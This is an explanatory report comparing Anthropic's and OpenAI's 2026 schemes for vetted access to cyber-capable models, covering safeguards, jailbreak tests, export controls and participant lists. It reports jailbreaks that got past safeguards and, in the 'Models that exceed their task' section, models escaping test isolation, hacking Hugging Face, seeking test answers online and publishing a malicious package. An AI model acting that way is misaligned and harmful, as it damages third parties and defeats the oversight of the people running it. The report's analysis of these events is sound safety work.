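On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing models like Mythos Preview and potentially causing severe harm. It repeated the point on June 2 and explained that, because cybersecurity is dual-use, the safeguards also have to be precise, or they would stop defenders along with attackers.

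In the same June announcement, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, which was too many to hand-pick.

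### One model, two releases

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Anthropic was still saying this a week before the release.

Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone. Its classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Fable 5's answers). When a classifier detects one of these, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Claude Mythos 5 was for Glasswing's members, and Anthropic removed its cyber safeguards. Anthropic expected members to find it about as good as Mythos Preview, or somewhat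 better, in most cases.

Suppose a volunteer who maintains the photo code in the earlier example asks Fable 5 to turn the missing size check into a working attack. The request goes to Opus 4.8 instead, which has its own safeguards. An engineer at a Glasswing company can ask Mythos 5 for the same thing and use the model's full capabilities. If both ask for help redesigning a website, they get essentially the same model.

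The release is hard to reconcile with the June 2 statement, though not impossible. Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards were strong, but Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people using the model for essays or spreadsheets, so a security engineer would run into the filters far more often.

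Anthropic must also have been testing these safeguards when it wrote that it had not yet developed them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions thousands of hours of attempts to break them in the weeks before the launch. In the launch post, Anthropic explains only that months of improvement had made them robust enough.

The test results were good but not conclusive. Anthropic's classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on its cyber evaluations, but nobody was trying to evade them. Harder tests involved jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of behaviours rather than a single one. One of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests, with and without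 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests.

AISI, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window. This is the most worrying result, since real attackers would have much more time. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them so slow and expensive to find that it could catch people before they used one widely.

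To help with this, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. It promised not to train new models on the data and to log every time an employee viewed it. It also cut the price of both models to $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, the 100-million-token run would cost between $1,000 and $5,000.

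### The government's order

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed both models under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic had to keep the models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so Glasswing's members could presumably go back to Mythos Preview.

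The order came after the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models over narrow jailbreaks like this one, no AI company could release anything new.

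If Anthropic's tests were right, the jailbreak only gave people abilities they could already get elsewhere. But it did get Fable 5 to do something the classifiers were meant to block, and Anthropic was not a neutral judge of how much that mattered.

The government eased its restrictions in stages. On June 26 it approved the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release the model to "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and customers got the model back the next day. Anthropic had pulled it 18 days earlier, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

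Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging than the earlier filters had. From then on, Anthropic also coordinated with the government on which Glasswing members could have access to Mythos 5.

### Findings without the model

In August Anthropic let many more defenders use Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could run the model inside Claude Security, its code-scanning tool. The customer chooses the code, Mythos 5 searches it for flaws, and the tool lists each flaw with a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. Customers cannot then ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit for one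 of the flaws. Anthropic planned to put the model into other companies' security products in the same way.

Anthropic reasoned that the worst misuse happens when someone can steer a model directly. That is probably right, and the arrangement removes most of the risk from exploit development. It reduces the risk from vulnerability discovery less, because a thief who has copied the code could also use a list of its serious flaws. Anthropic describes the tool as scanning code that the customer owns, but does not explain in the announcement how it checks ownership.

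### Three tiers of verified access

On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program and opened Mythos models to applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page for applicants, defines three tiers. All three include the latest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and the tier determines which safeguards Anthropic relaxes.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
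|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking suspected flaws | Authorised penetration tests and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids or flight systems |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
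| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None |

Defense Access is the biggest change from April. A freelance researcher who looks for flaws can now apply with a paid subscription, a government photo ID and a description of the work, and may have to take a live selfie. In April that researcher could not have bought access to Mythos Preview. But exploit development, the skill that had worried Anthropic most, is available only from the second tier up, and the second tier is closed to individuals.

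A red team attacks its own organisation's systems, or a client's, to find weaknesses before criminals do. To get Red Team Access, an in-house team must show that its company runs a serious security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It must also prove its skill, for instance with professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. A small testing firm without an established accreditation must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers.

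Unlike the Glasswing announcements, the help page also sets out security requirements in detail. Applicants for Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. They must also replace their API keys, the secret codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, the second proof must be one that a fake login page cannot capture, and long-lived keys are forbidden. For Red Team Access, organisations must also run background checks, control the devices their staff use and limit outgoing network connections. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with protection against malicious software. These rules would make it harder to steal a member's access, but organisations mostly attest to their own compliance, and the April incident reportedly involved one of Anthropic's vendors,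 not a member.

To compare the access tiers, Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated cyber operations, five times each. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request for a user outside the programme. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34.

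The safeguards therefore separate defensive from offensive work quite well, though not perfectly. Four successes in 50 is a low rate, but a dishonest member of the lowest tier could keep trying until Anthropic's monitoring detected the pattern. The test used Opus 5.5, so the results may not carry over to a Mythos model.

No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, the mass destruction of data or physical damage. All members also need separate approval before they use the models for customers. A security firm can get approval for a service in which its own staff run the model and check the results before handing them over. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

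Anthropic can refuse applicants even if they have good security. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed several grounds for refusal, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Glasswing's members moved straight to Specialized Access and did not need new approval for the models they already used. New applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews each of them in depth with the US government. It advises most operators of critical infrastructure that Defense Access is enough. Many Glasswing members joined because they maintain important software, not because they run test attacks on infrastructure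 such as power grids, so some might not qualify for Specialized Access if they applied today. Anthropic presumably did not want to take away abilities they had relied on for months.

Access to the programme now differs between cloud services. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that its staff can review what the automatic monitors flag. Amazon Bedrock does not yet support this review, so only organisations exempt from the retention requirement can use the programme there. Anthropic is working on a system that would keep the data in storage the customer controls.

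By late November the restricted model was Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. The 100-million-token run would now cost between $800 and $4,000. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, so Anthropic now uses vetting only to decide which safeguards to remove.

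## How OpenAI controlled access under Daybreak

OpenAI controlled access under Daybreak, which it launched on May 11, through Trusted Access for Cyber, a vetting scheme it had started three months earlier. From the start, OpenAI sold its strongest model to the public and used vetting to decide how much security work the model would do for each customer. Anthropic reached roughly the same position in October.

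In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the approach as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. That was true for people who passed the checks, but OpenAI kept its restrictions for everyone else and added more when it released GPT-5.5.

### The three levels at launch

Paying customers could use GPT-5.5 at the default level without proving anything about themselves or their work. The model would review code for security problems, write patches and help work out how someone might attack a program, which covers what most programmers need.

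The default level also had the strictest safeguards. The GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes two filters that ran during use, in addition to the trained refusals. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model then judged what kind of threat a reply might pose and blocked the riskiest replies. If an account looked suspicious, OpenAI could review it, usually by machine and sometimes by hand. It could then tighten the account's restrictions, suggest that the user apply for Trusted Access, or ban the user.

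With GPT-5.5, OpenAI extended the filters to large automated searches for vulnerabilities and to exploits that chain several steps. It acknowledged that both could help defenders a great deal, but wanted to reserve them for verified users. So OpenAI and Anthropic both meant to limit advanced exploit development to people they trusted.

GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber was GPT-5.5 with looser filters, and OpenAI recommended it to most defenders. Individuals had to prove their identity with a photo of their government ID, which an outside company, Persona, processed for OpenAI. Organisations applied separately. OpenAI could ask applicants about their security skills, their planned work and the account they would use, and approval was not automatic.

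In April OpenAI promised to choose users by clear, objective criteria and to automate the process over time. An ID check fits that description, but by June OpenAI was also weighing an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That criterion requires judgement and probably favours a well-known security company over a lone researcher.

Approved users could ask the model to find and rank vulnerabilities, analyse malware, reverse-engineer programs without their source code, write rules for detecting attacks, and check patches. OpenAI still blocked help with stealing passwords, hiding from a system's defenders, keeping access after a break-in, deploying malware, and attacking other people's systems.

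OpenAI also tried to stop criminals from taking over verified users' accounts. From June 1, individuals who used its most capable and permissive models had to turn on a login method that a fake web page cannot capture. Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems had this protection. Approved users could not share their access, so a company could not use it to power a product for its customers. OpenAI wanted each organisation to reserve a separate workspace for security work so that ordinary customer traffic would not get the looser filters.

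GPT-5.5-Cyber, the limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, refused the fewest requests. It was for authorised work, such as red teaming and penetration testing, that was still sometimes refused under Trusted Access. Approval for Trusted Access did not automatically include access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, and no contract or purchase could guarantee it. OpenAI paired the preview with stronger identity checks, monitoring for misuse and limits on what each user could do with the model.

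An example published by OpenAI shows how the three access levels differed. A user asked for a working demonstration of how to exploit a publicly known flaw. The default model refused, and the model with Trusted Access wrote one. When the user then asked to try the demonstration on a live system, that model declined and offered to help check systems the user owned. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out that second request.

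The request for a live test gave the target's address but no evidence that the user had permission to attack it. OpenAI therefore relied on what it had learned about the user beforehand and on monitoring afterwards. OpenAI chose both examples itself, so they are better evidence of where it meant to set limits than of how reliably the models followed them.

### Errors in both directions

Vetting achieves little if people can get past the safeguards without it. In six hours of expert work, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not check the final set-up because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. Separately, OpenAI had outside experts attack the safeguards and reported that the final set-up blocked every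 serious jailbreak confirmed in that work.

The response is only partly reassuring. Blocking known jailbreaks is easier than resisting new ones, and AISI did not get to try new ones on the final version. Six hours of expert work would deter a casual criminal, but a well-funded group could afford it, and anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it. People who used one would get from the default model what OpenAI meant to reserve for verified users, though OpenAI's account monitoring might still catch them.

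The safeguards also hindered legitimate defenders. In July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. According to Fortune (2026), the company tried to use an AI lab's model in its defence, but the model's cyber guardrails hindered its response team, so it turned to an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This suggests that an application process is of limited use to a company that discovers it needs access during an attack, since it would have to apply in advance as a precaution.

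### From more permissive to more capable

When Daybreak launched, C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak”* called GPT-5.5-Cyber the "most permissive and powerful version" of the model. It was the most permissive, but OpenAI had trained the May preview mainly to refuse less, and its abilities were about the same as those of the model on general sale. The difference between permissiveness and power may hardly matter to a penetration tester, since a skilled model is no use if it refuses the job. It matters more for judging the risk of stolen access to the preview, which would have given someone fewer refusals but little additional ability.

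OpenAI also trained the June version for skill. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests long searches for flaws in complex software, it scored 69.8% to GPT-5.5's 63.1%. The widest gap was on ExploitGym, where it turned 39.5% of known flaws into working exploits, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5.

Some of that gap may come from refusals, because declining a task counts as failing it. OpenAI's figures also can't be compared reliably with those from other testers. In the original *ExploitGym* results, GPT-5.5 exploited about 13% of the flaws, half of what OpenAI reported for the same model, presumably because the two teams ran the test differently. Comparing OpenAI's 39.5% for the new model with Mythos Preview's 17% in the original results therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic.

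From June, OpenAI reserved a more capable model, as well as a more permissive one, for its strictest level of access. This made its approach more like Anthropic's with Mythos Preview, although the gap between OpenAI's public and restricted models was smaller.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

On August 10 OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders its general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adapted to defensive work. Daybreak Red gave them models trained specifically for cybersecurity, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from OpenAI's models and others.

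The two tiers correspond to two ways of keeping a model from answering a request, filters and trained refusals. A filter is separate software, so a company can switch it off for one customer, but a trained refusal is part of the model. For Blue, OpenAI removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol but left its trained refusals in place. To offer a version with fewer trained refusals, OpenAI had to train another model.

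OpenAI measured the difference with its own test of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them at the default level, with its filters on, and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

On these requests, trained refusals accounted for nearly all the blocking. When the model refuses, a filter has nothing left to block, so removing the filter makes almost no difference. The half-point gain from Blue therefore doesn't show whether the filters are weak. OpenAI would have to test them on a model that doesn't refuse these requests.

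Anthropic's October test suggests that Anthropic relies more on filters and OpenAI more on training, though the two companies used different tasks. The safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked everything for ordinary users and nothing for users with Red Team Access, apparently with the same model underneath. Filters are easier to adjust for each customer, but trained refusals stay in place when a filter fails or someone gets around it.

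The completion rates, including the 95.0%, measure how often a model responds to a request, not how often its answer works. The requests were also extreme examples of security work. Blue is for tasks such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins, where its customers would presumably be refused far less often than 98 times in 100.

Despite the 2.0% figure, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access does write exploits in at least some settings. When OpenAI ran it on ExploitBench, the test of browser exploits, it did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit. Whether Sol refuses probably depends a good deal on how a request describes its purpose and target, which a dishonest customer can misrepresent.

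GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym and at finding serious, previously unknown flaws. It did worse on a test that also graded the written report, which OpenAI said was because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Its clearest advantage was that it refused fewer cybersecurity requests than Sol did.

Training also explains the jump from 57.3% to 95.0%, since both figures come from models in the Red tier. Security researchers had complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing legitimate requests. In one example OpenAI published, a user asks for a tool that gets around a computer's protection for stored logins, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber writes it. OpenAI's list of blocked activities in May had included stealing credentials, so here too OpenAI was relying on its vetting.

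OpenAI tightened the vetting at the same time. Applicants for either tier had to verify their identity, accept limits on use and make legal declarations about their work. From September 1, every individual account in Daybreak also needed a hardware security key, a physical device required to log in, so that a criminal who tricked a defender into revealing a password still couldn't get into the account.

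### Models that exceed their task

Checking users does not stop a model from exceeding its task, and both companies had incidents in 2026 in which this happened. In July, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet during cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names the models' attempts to find test answers online as a main cause. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software comes, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further case, reported by AISI, in which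 Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a British government test. The people running all these tests would have passed any identity check. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out an attack, but penetration testers do give it such instructions. Anthropic also found that the cyber filters on Fable 5 would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. Verified users often work with such filters relaxed, so they may be more exposed to such failures than the public.

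In August OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry risks of both misuse and misalignment, meaning that they may act against their users' intentions. It urged Daybreak customers who used Codex to turn on a mode that reviews risky actions before the model takes them. It also advised them to state which systems the model may access, and to keep it away from the open internet and from systems in daily use. The advice is sensible, but it leaves much of the work to customers, and OpenAI's own isolation measures had failed the month before.

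OpenAI later tried to address the problem in training. On November 5, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which draws on reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, the training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI added monitoring for rule-breaking by the model. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model kept to its limits better than earlier ones. That is encouraging, but a model may behave differently outside a simulation, especially one that resembles an incident it has trained on.

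### How the rules converged

By the end of November, Daybreak's rules were stricter than in August. OpenAI originally offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations, but it now accepts applications for Red only from organisations. A few individuals have access as an exception. All Red organisations can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but they need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber and must connect to it from internet addresses registered in advance. After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and users of the Codex app must then turn it on themselves. These steps reduce the chance that someone will accidentally use a permissive model for ordinary work.

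Blue has also become less useful for the newest models. It still reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two of the GPT-6 models. For GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, it reduces refusals only inside an organisation that also has Red. For GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a Blue customer gets the same safeguards as the public. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain why, but concern about the models' abilities is a likely reason. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had delayed Astra after it reached a critical level of hacking ability in safety tests.

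Some security researchers object that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can remove the guardrails from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The complaint has some merit, since a criminal needs nobody's approval, and Hugging Face had ended up with an open model for the same reason. But a verified researcher can still use GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals, and a slightly older model is probably good enough for much defensive work.

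OpenAI offered individuals more access than Anthropic did in May, but by November this had partly reversed. In May, a freelance researcher could verify an ID and get fewer refusals from OpenAI's best public model, but could not apply for Mythos Preview unless they maintained open-source software. In November, the same researcher could apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, which relaxes some safeguards on Mythos 5.2, while OpenAI would not relax any on GPT-6.2 Astra for them. However, Anthropic's lowest tier still blocks most offensive work.

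Anthropic now also publishes more specific criteria than OpenAI. OpenAI says in general terms that it considers applicants' identity, the risk, the intended use and what they could contribute to security, while Anthropic specifies the evidence each kind of applicant needs for Red Team Access. OpenAI promised objective criteria in April, but a small testing firm could predict Anthropic's decision more easily than OpenAI's.

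The companies also set similar rules for security firms that want to use the models on behalf of customers. In June OpenAI set up a partner programme that let these firms build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into their products without giving customers direct access to the model. Anthropic announced a comparable arrangement for Mythos 5 in August. Both companies' ordinary approval covers only an organisation's internal work, so firms need a further agreement to use the models for customers.

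The two companies still differ on data retention. Most members of Anthropic's programme must accept it, while OpenAI handles it separately from Daybreak approval, though a customer who uses GPT-6 Cyber without retention must set up a special form of safety processing. Anthropic also caps the number of approved users in its upper tiers, while OpenAI publishes no such cap for Red.

The table's May columns show the rules around Daybreak's launch, and its autumn columns show those at the end of November. By then, the companies' rules had converged most closely on offensive work, which both companies reserve for organisations that apply and pass a stricter review.

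| | OpenAI, May | Anthropic, May | OpenAI, autumn | Anthropic, autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards | Opus 4.7 with standard safeguards; no Mythos-class model | GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards | Fable 5.2 with standard safeguards |
| Verified defenders | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5 | Fewer blocks on Opus and Sonnet only | Blue: fewer refusals on older models, but none on GPT-6.2 | Defense Access: fewer blocks, including on Mythos 5.2 |
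| Authorised offensive work | GPT-5.5-Cyber, for selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Mythos Preview, for Glasswing's members | Red: organisations only, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Red Team or Specialized Access: organisations only |
| Route to the most permissive access | Application and extra vetting | Anthropic's selection; open-source maintainers could apply | Application and extra vetting | Application and extra vetting; Glasswing's members moved over automatically |
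| Account security | Phishing-resistant login for the most permissive models from June 1 | No detailed public requirements for Glasswing | Hardware keys for individual accounts | Multi-factor login and short-lived keys, with stricter rules in the upper tiers |
| Work for customers | Outside Trusted Access | No detailed public rules for Glasswing | Through a separate partner programme | With separate approval for each service or product |

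## Which companies and governments got access

Anthropic and OpenAI had different rules for choosing defenders, but many companies got models from both. Government access differed more. By late June OpenAI had agreements with six countries and with ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. ENISA did not get a Mythos model until September, partly because of the US government.

### Two ways of choosing defenders

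Anthropic chose organisations by how many others depend on their software. If thousands of websites use the same code to process photos, fixing that code can protect all of them, so by this reasoning three volunteers who maintain the code matter more than any single website. Anthropic wrote that its partners' systems made up a very large part of the world's shared "attack surface", the places where an attacker could try to get in.

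OpenAI let defenders apply for access without an invitation and promised to judge them by objective criteria, such as a verified identity. In April, OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It aimed to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software.

Anthropic's rule protects many people for each organisation it admits, which suits a model that Anthropic wanted few people to use. But it does little for a hospital that runs old software nobody else has. OpenAI's rule lets the hospital apply, provided someone there has heard of the programme and has time to use it. Many small organisations have no such person, but OpenAI also recruited security vendors, which could use its models on their customers' behalf.

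### Glasswing's members

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners on April 7. The last column of the table shows which of them OpenAI also named as participants in its own programmes between April and June.

| Glasswing launch partner | What others depend on it for | Named by OpenAI, April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | No |
| Apple | Phones, computers and their operating systems | No |
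| Broadcom | Chips and business software | No |
| Cisco | Network equipment | Yes |
| CrowdStrike | Software that detects attacks on computers | Yes |
| Google | The Chrome browser, Android and cloud computing | No |
| JPMorganChase | Banking | Yes |
| The Linux Foundation | Support for widely used open-source projects | No |
| Microsoft | Windows, office software and cloud computing | No |
| NVIDIA | The chips that run most AI models | Yes |
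| Palo Alto Networks | Firewalls and other network security | Yes |

Many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic did not name the 40 or more other organisations that got the model at launch. Some early users have since identified themselves. Cloudflare published an account of its tests, and Dragos, which protects industrial systems, confirmed in June that it had the model.

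On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. They expanded coverage of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, important industries that had few organisations in the April group. Many were vendors whose code governments and other organisations rely on.

Anthropic did not explain how it estimated that, for most of these members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If just over half of the 150 organisations each reached 100 million people, the total would be about 7.6 billion, close to the world's population. These groups of people must therefore overlap a great deal, since the same person may depend on a phone network, a power company and a maker of hospital software.

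The 100-million test is a reasonable way to find where an attack would spread furthest, but it does not measure how badly an organisation needs help. A software giant with hundreds of security engineers would pass easily, while a small town's water company would fail, even though it probably has more unfixed flaws per engineer. Anthropic could still help the water company indirectly if the maker of its control software was a member.

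*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) put the membership at about 200 firms in June. Anthropic planned to expand it, giving priority to more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

Most of Anthropic's financial support was credits for using the model. At list prices, the full $100 million in credits would pay for more than 28,000 attempts of the kind AISI made on its cyber ranges, at about $3,500 each. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source groups. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security projects, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many free programs that run on servers.

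The donations were small compared with the credits, which pay for a model to find more flaws. But volunteers may have needed cash more, because it can pay people to check the reports and write patches.

### OpenAI's members and vendors

OpenAI published its first list of participating organisations on April 16, more than three weeks before it launched Daybreak. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 organisations. Eight are banks or investment firms, including Bank of America, Citi and Goldman Sachs. The others include Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA, Oracle and Palo Alto Networks.

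The same announcement named the first recipients of the $10 million in credits that OpenAI had promised in February. Socket and Semgrep work to secure the outside code that programmers build into their products, while Calif and Trail of Bits do vulnerability research. Semgrep later published the August test in which Mythos did badly. The grant is another reason for caution about that result, though it doesn't show that the test was biased.

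On May 7 OpenAI explained why it was recruiting security vendors, describing a cycle in which each kind protects customers at a different stage. For the photo flaw, a researcher would first find the missing check and help the volunteers fix it. A company such as Snyk or Socket could then stop programmers from adding the old version to new products. SentinelOne could watch for attacks on websites that still ran the old code, and a network company could block photos with false size notes before they reached those websites.

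This is a good argument for including vendors, because it addresses the patch gap. The volunteers cannot force thousands of websites to install their patch, but a network company can protect many of its customers at once with a single rule. Anthropic's choice of Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks suggests that it also saw this benefit.

When OpenAI launched Daybreak on May 11, the vendors already working with it included Cisco, Oracle, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Akamai and Zscaler, according to CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*. All of them sell security products or run large parts of other companies' computing.

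In June OpenAI gave vendors a formal role through the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. The first 28 companies included IBM, Okta and Tenable, along with consultancies such as Accenture, EY and KPMG. A hospital that already pays one of these firms, for example, could have it run GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access on the hospital's software. The hospital would get the findings and fixes, but OpenAI gave only the partners direct access to the model.

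In August OpenAI let partners apply for Daybreak Red as well as Blue, so they could also use its specialised models for penetration tests. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) notes that partners agree the limits of each job with the customer and review the findings before anyone acts on them. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to vet every customer, but it relies on partners to check that customers own the systems being tested. The arrangement also does little for organisations that cannot afford a security vendor.

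On September 3, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, and aimed to have recipients use the full amount within six months (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). It gave priority to water and electricity providers, state and local governments, community banks, non-profits, open-source maintainers and others with small security teams. It planned to start in the United States and later expand to partner countries.

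OpenAI also announced a pilot with MS-ISAC, an American organisation that shares information about cyberattacks among thousands of public bodies, including schools, hospitals and utilities. The pilot combined access to the models with training and practical help. This is probably more useful to a small water company than access alone, because someone has to decide which findings matter and repair the system without cutting off the water.

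OpenAI's commitment was ten times Anthropic's $100 million in credits, but the two sums are hard to compare. OpenAI's included training and support, and the company did not say how much would go to each. Both companies presumably value access at their own prices, which are higher than their costs of running the models.

By September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. That is about ten times Glasswing's membership in June, and although one organisation may have several workspaces, OpenAI had clearly reached more defenders. However, the 2,000 include customers with only Blue access, whereas Glasswing's members could use Mythos Preview to write exploits.

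OpenAI's members included law enforcement and defence organisations. Under its October rules, Anthropic is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve such customers, so these groups may find it easier to get access from OpenAI.

In June, OpenAI set up Patch the Planet for open-source maintainers with the security firm Trail of Bits. The program pays researchers to check suspected flaws and draft fixes before sending them to a project. More than 30 projects agreed to take part, including curl and the programming languages Python and Go. They also receive credits, a paid ChatGPT plan and conditional access to Codex Security. A project's few volunteers may receive more reports than they can read. Paying researchers addresses this problem, which Anthropic's donations were too small to solve.

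### The same companies on both lists

Five of Anthropic's eleven launch partners appeared on OpenAI's list nine days later. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were later among the vendors at Daybreak's launch, and joined OpenAI's partner programme in June. Cloudflare used Mythos Preview and also worked with OpenAI from April. Tenable tested Mythos Preview and also joined OpenAI's programme. curl accepted help from both companies.

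The overlap means that the security industry is not neatly split between Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies compete for customers, but a security vendor has good reasons to use both. One model may find flaws that the other misses, and relying on a single supplier is risky. Users of Mythos 5, for example, lost access when Anthropic switched it off in June.

Business ties did not determine which companies joined which program. Microsoft, long one of OpenAI's main investors, was a launch partner in Glasswing. Amazon was also a launch partner, and its researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards that led to the June shutdown.

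Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were on Anthropic's list but not on the lists that OpenAI published from April to June. Anthropic therefore had closer ties to the makers of the largest operating systems and browsers, who can fix their own code directly. Defenders in OpenAI's programme still examined some of that code and reported flaws in Apple's Safari browser and Chrome's V8 engine.

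### The US government as user and gatekeeper

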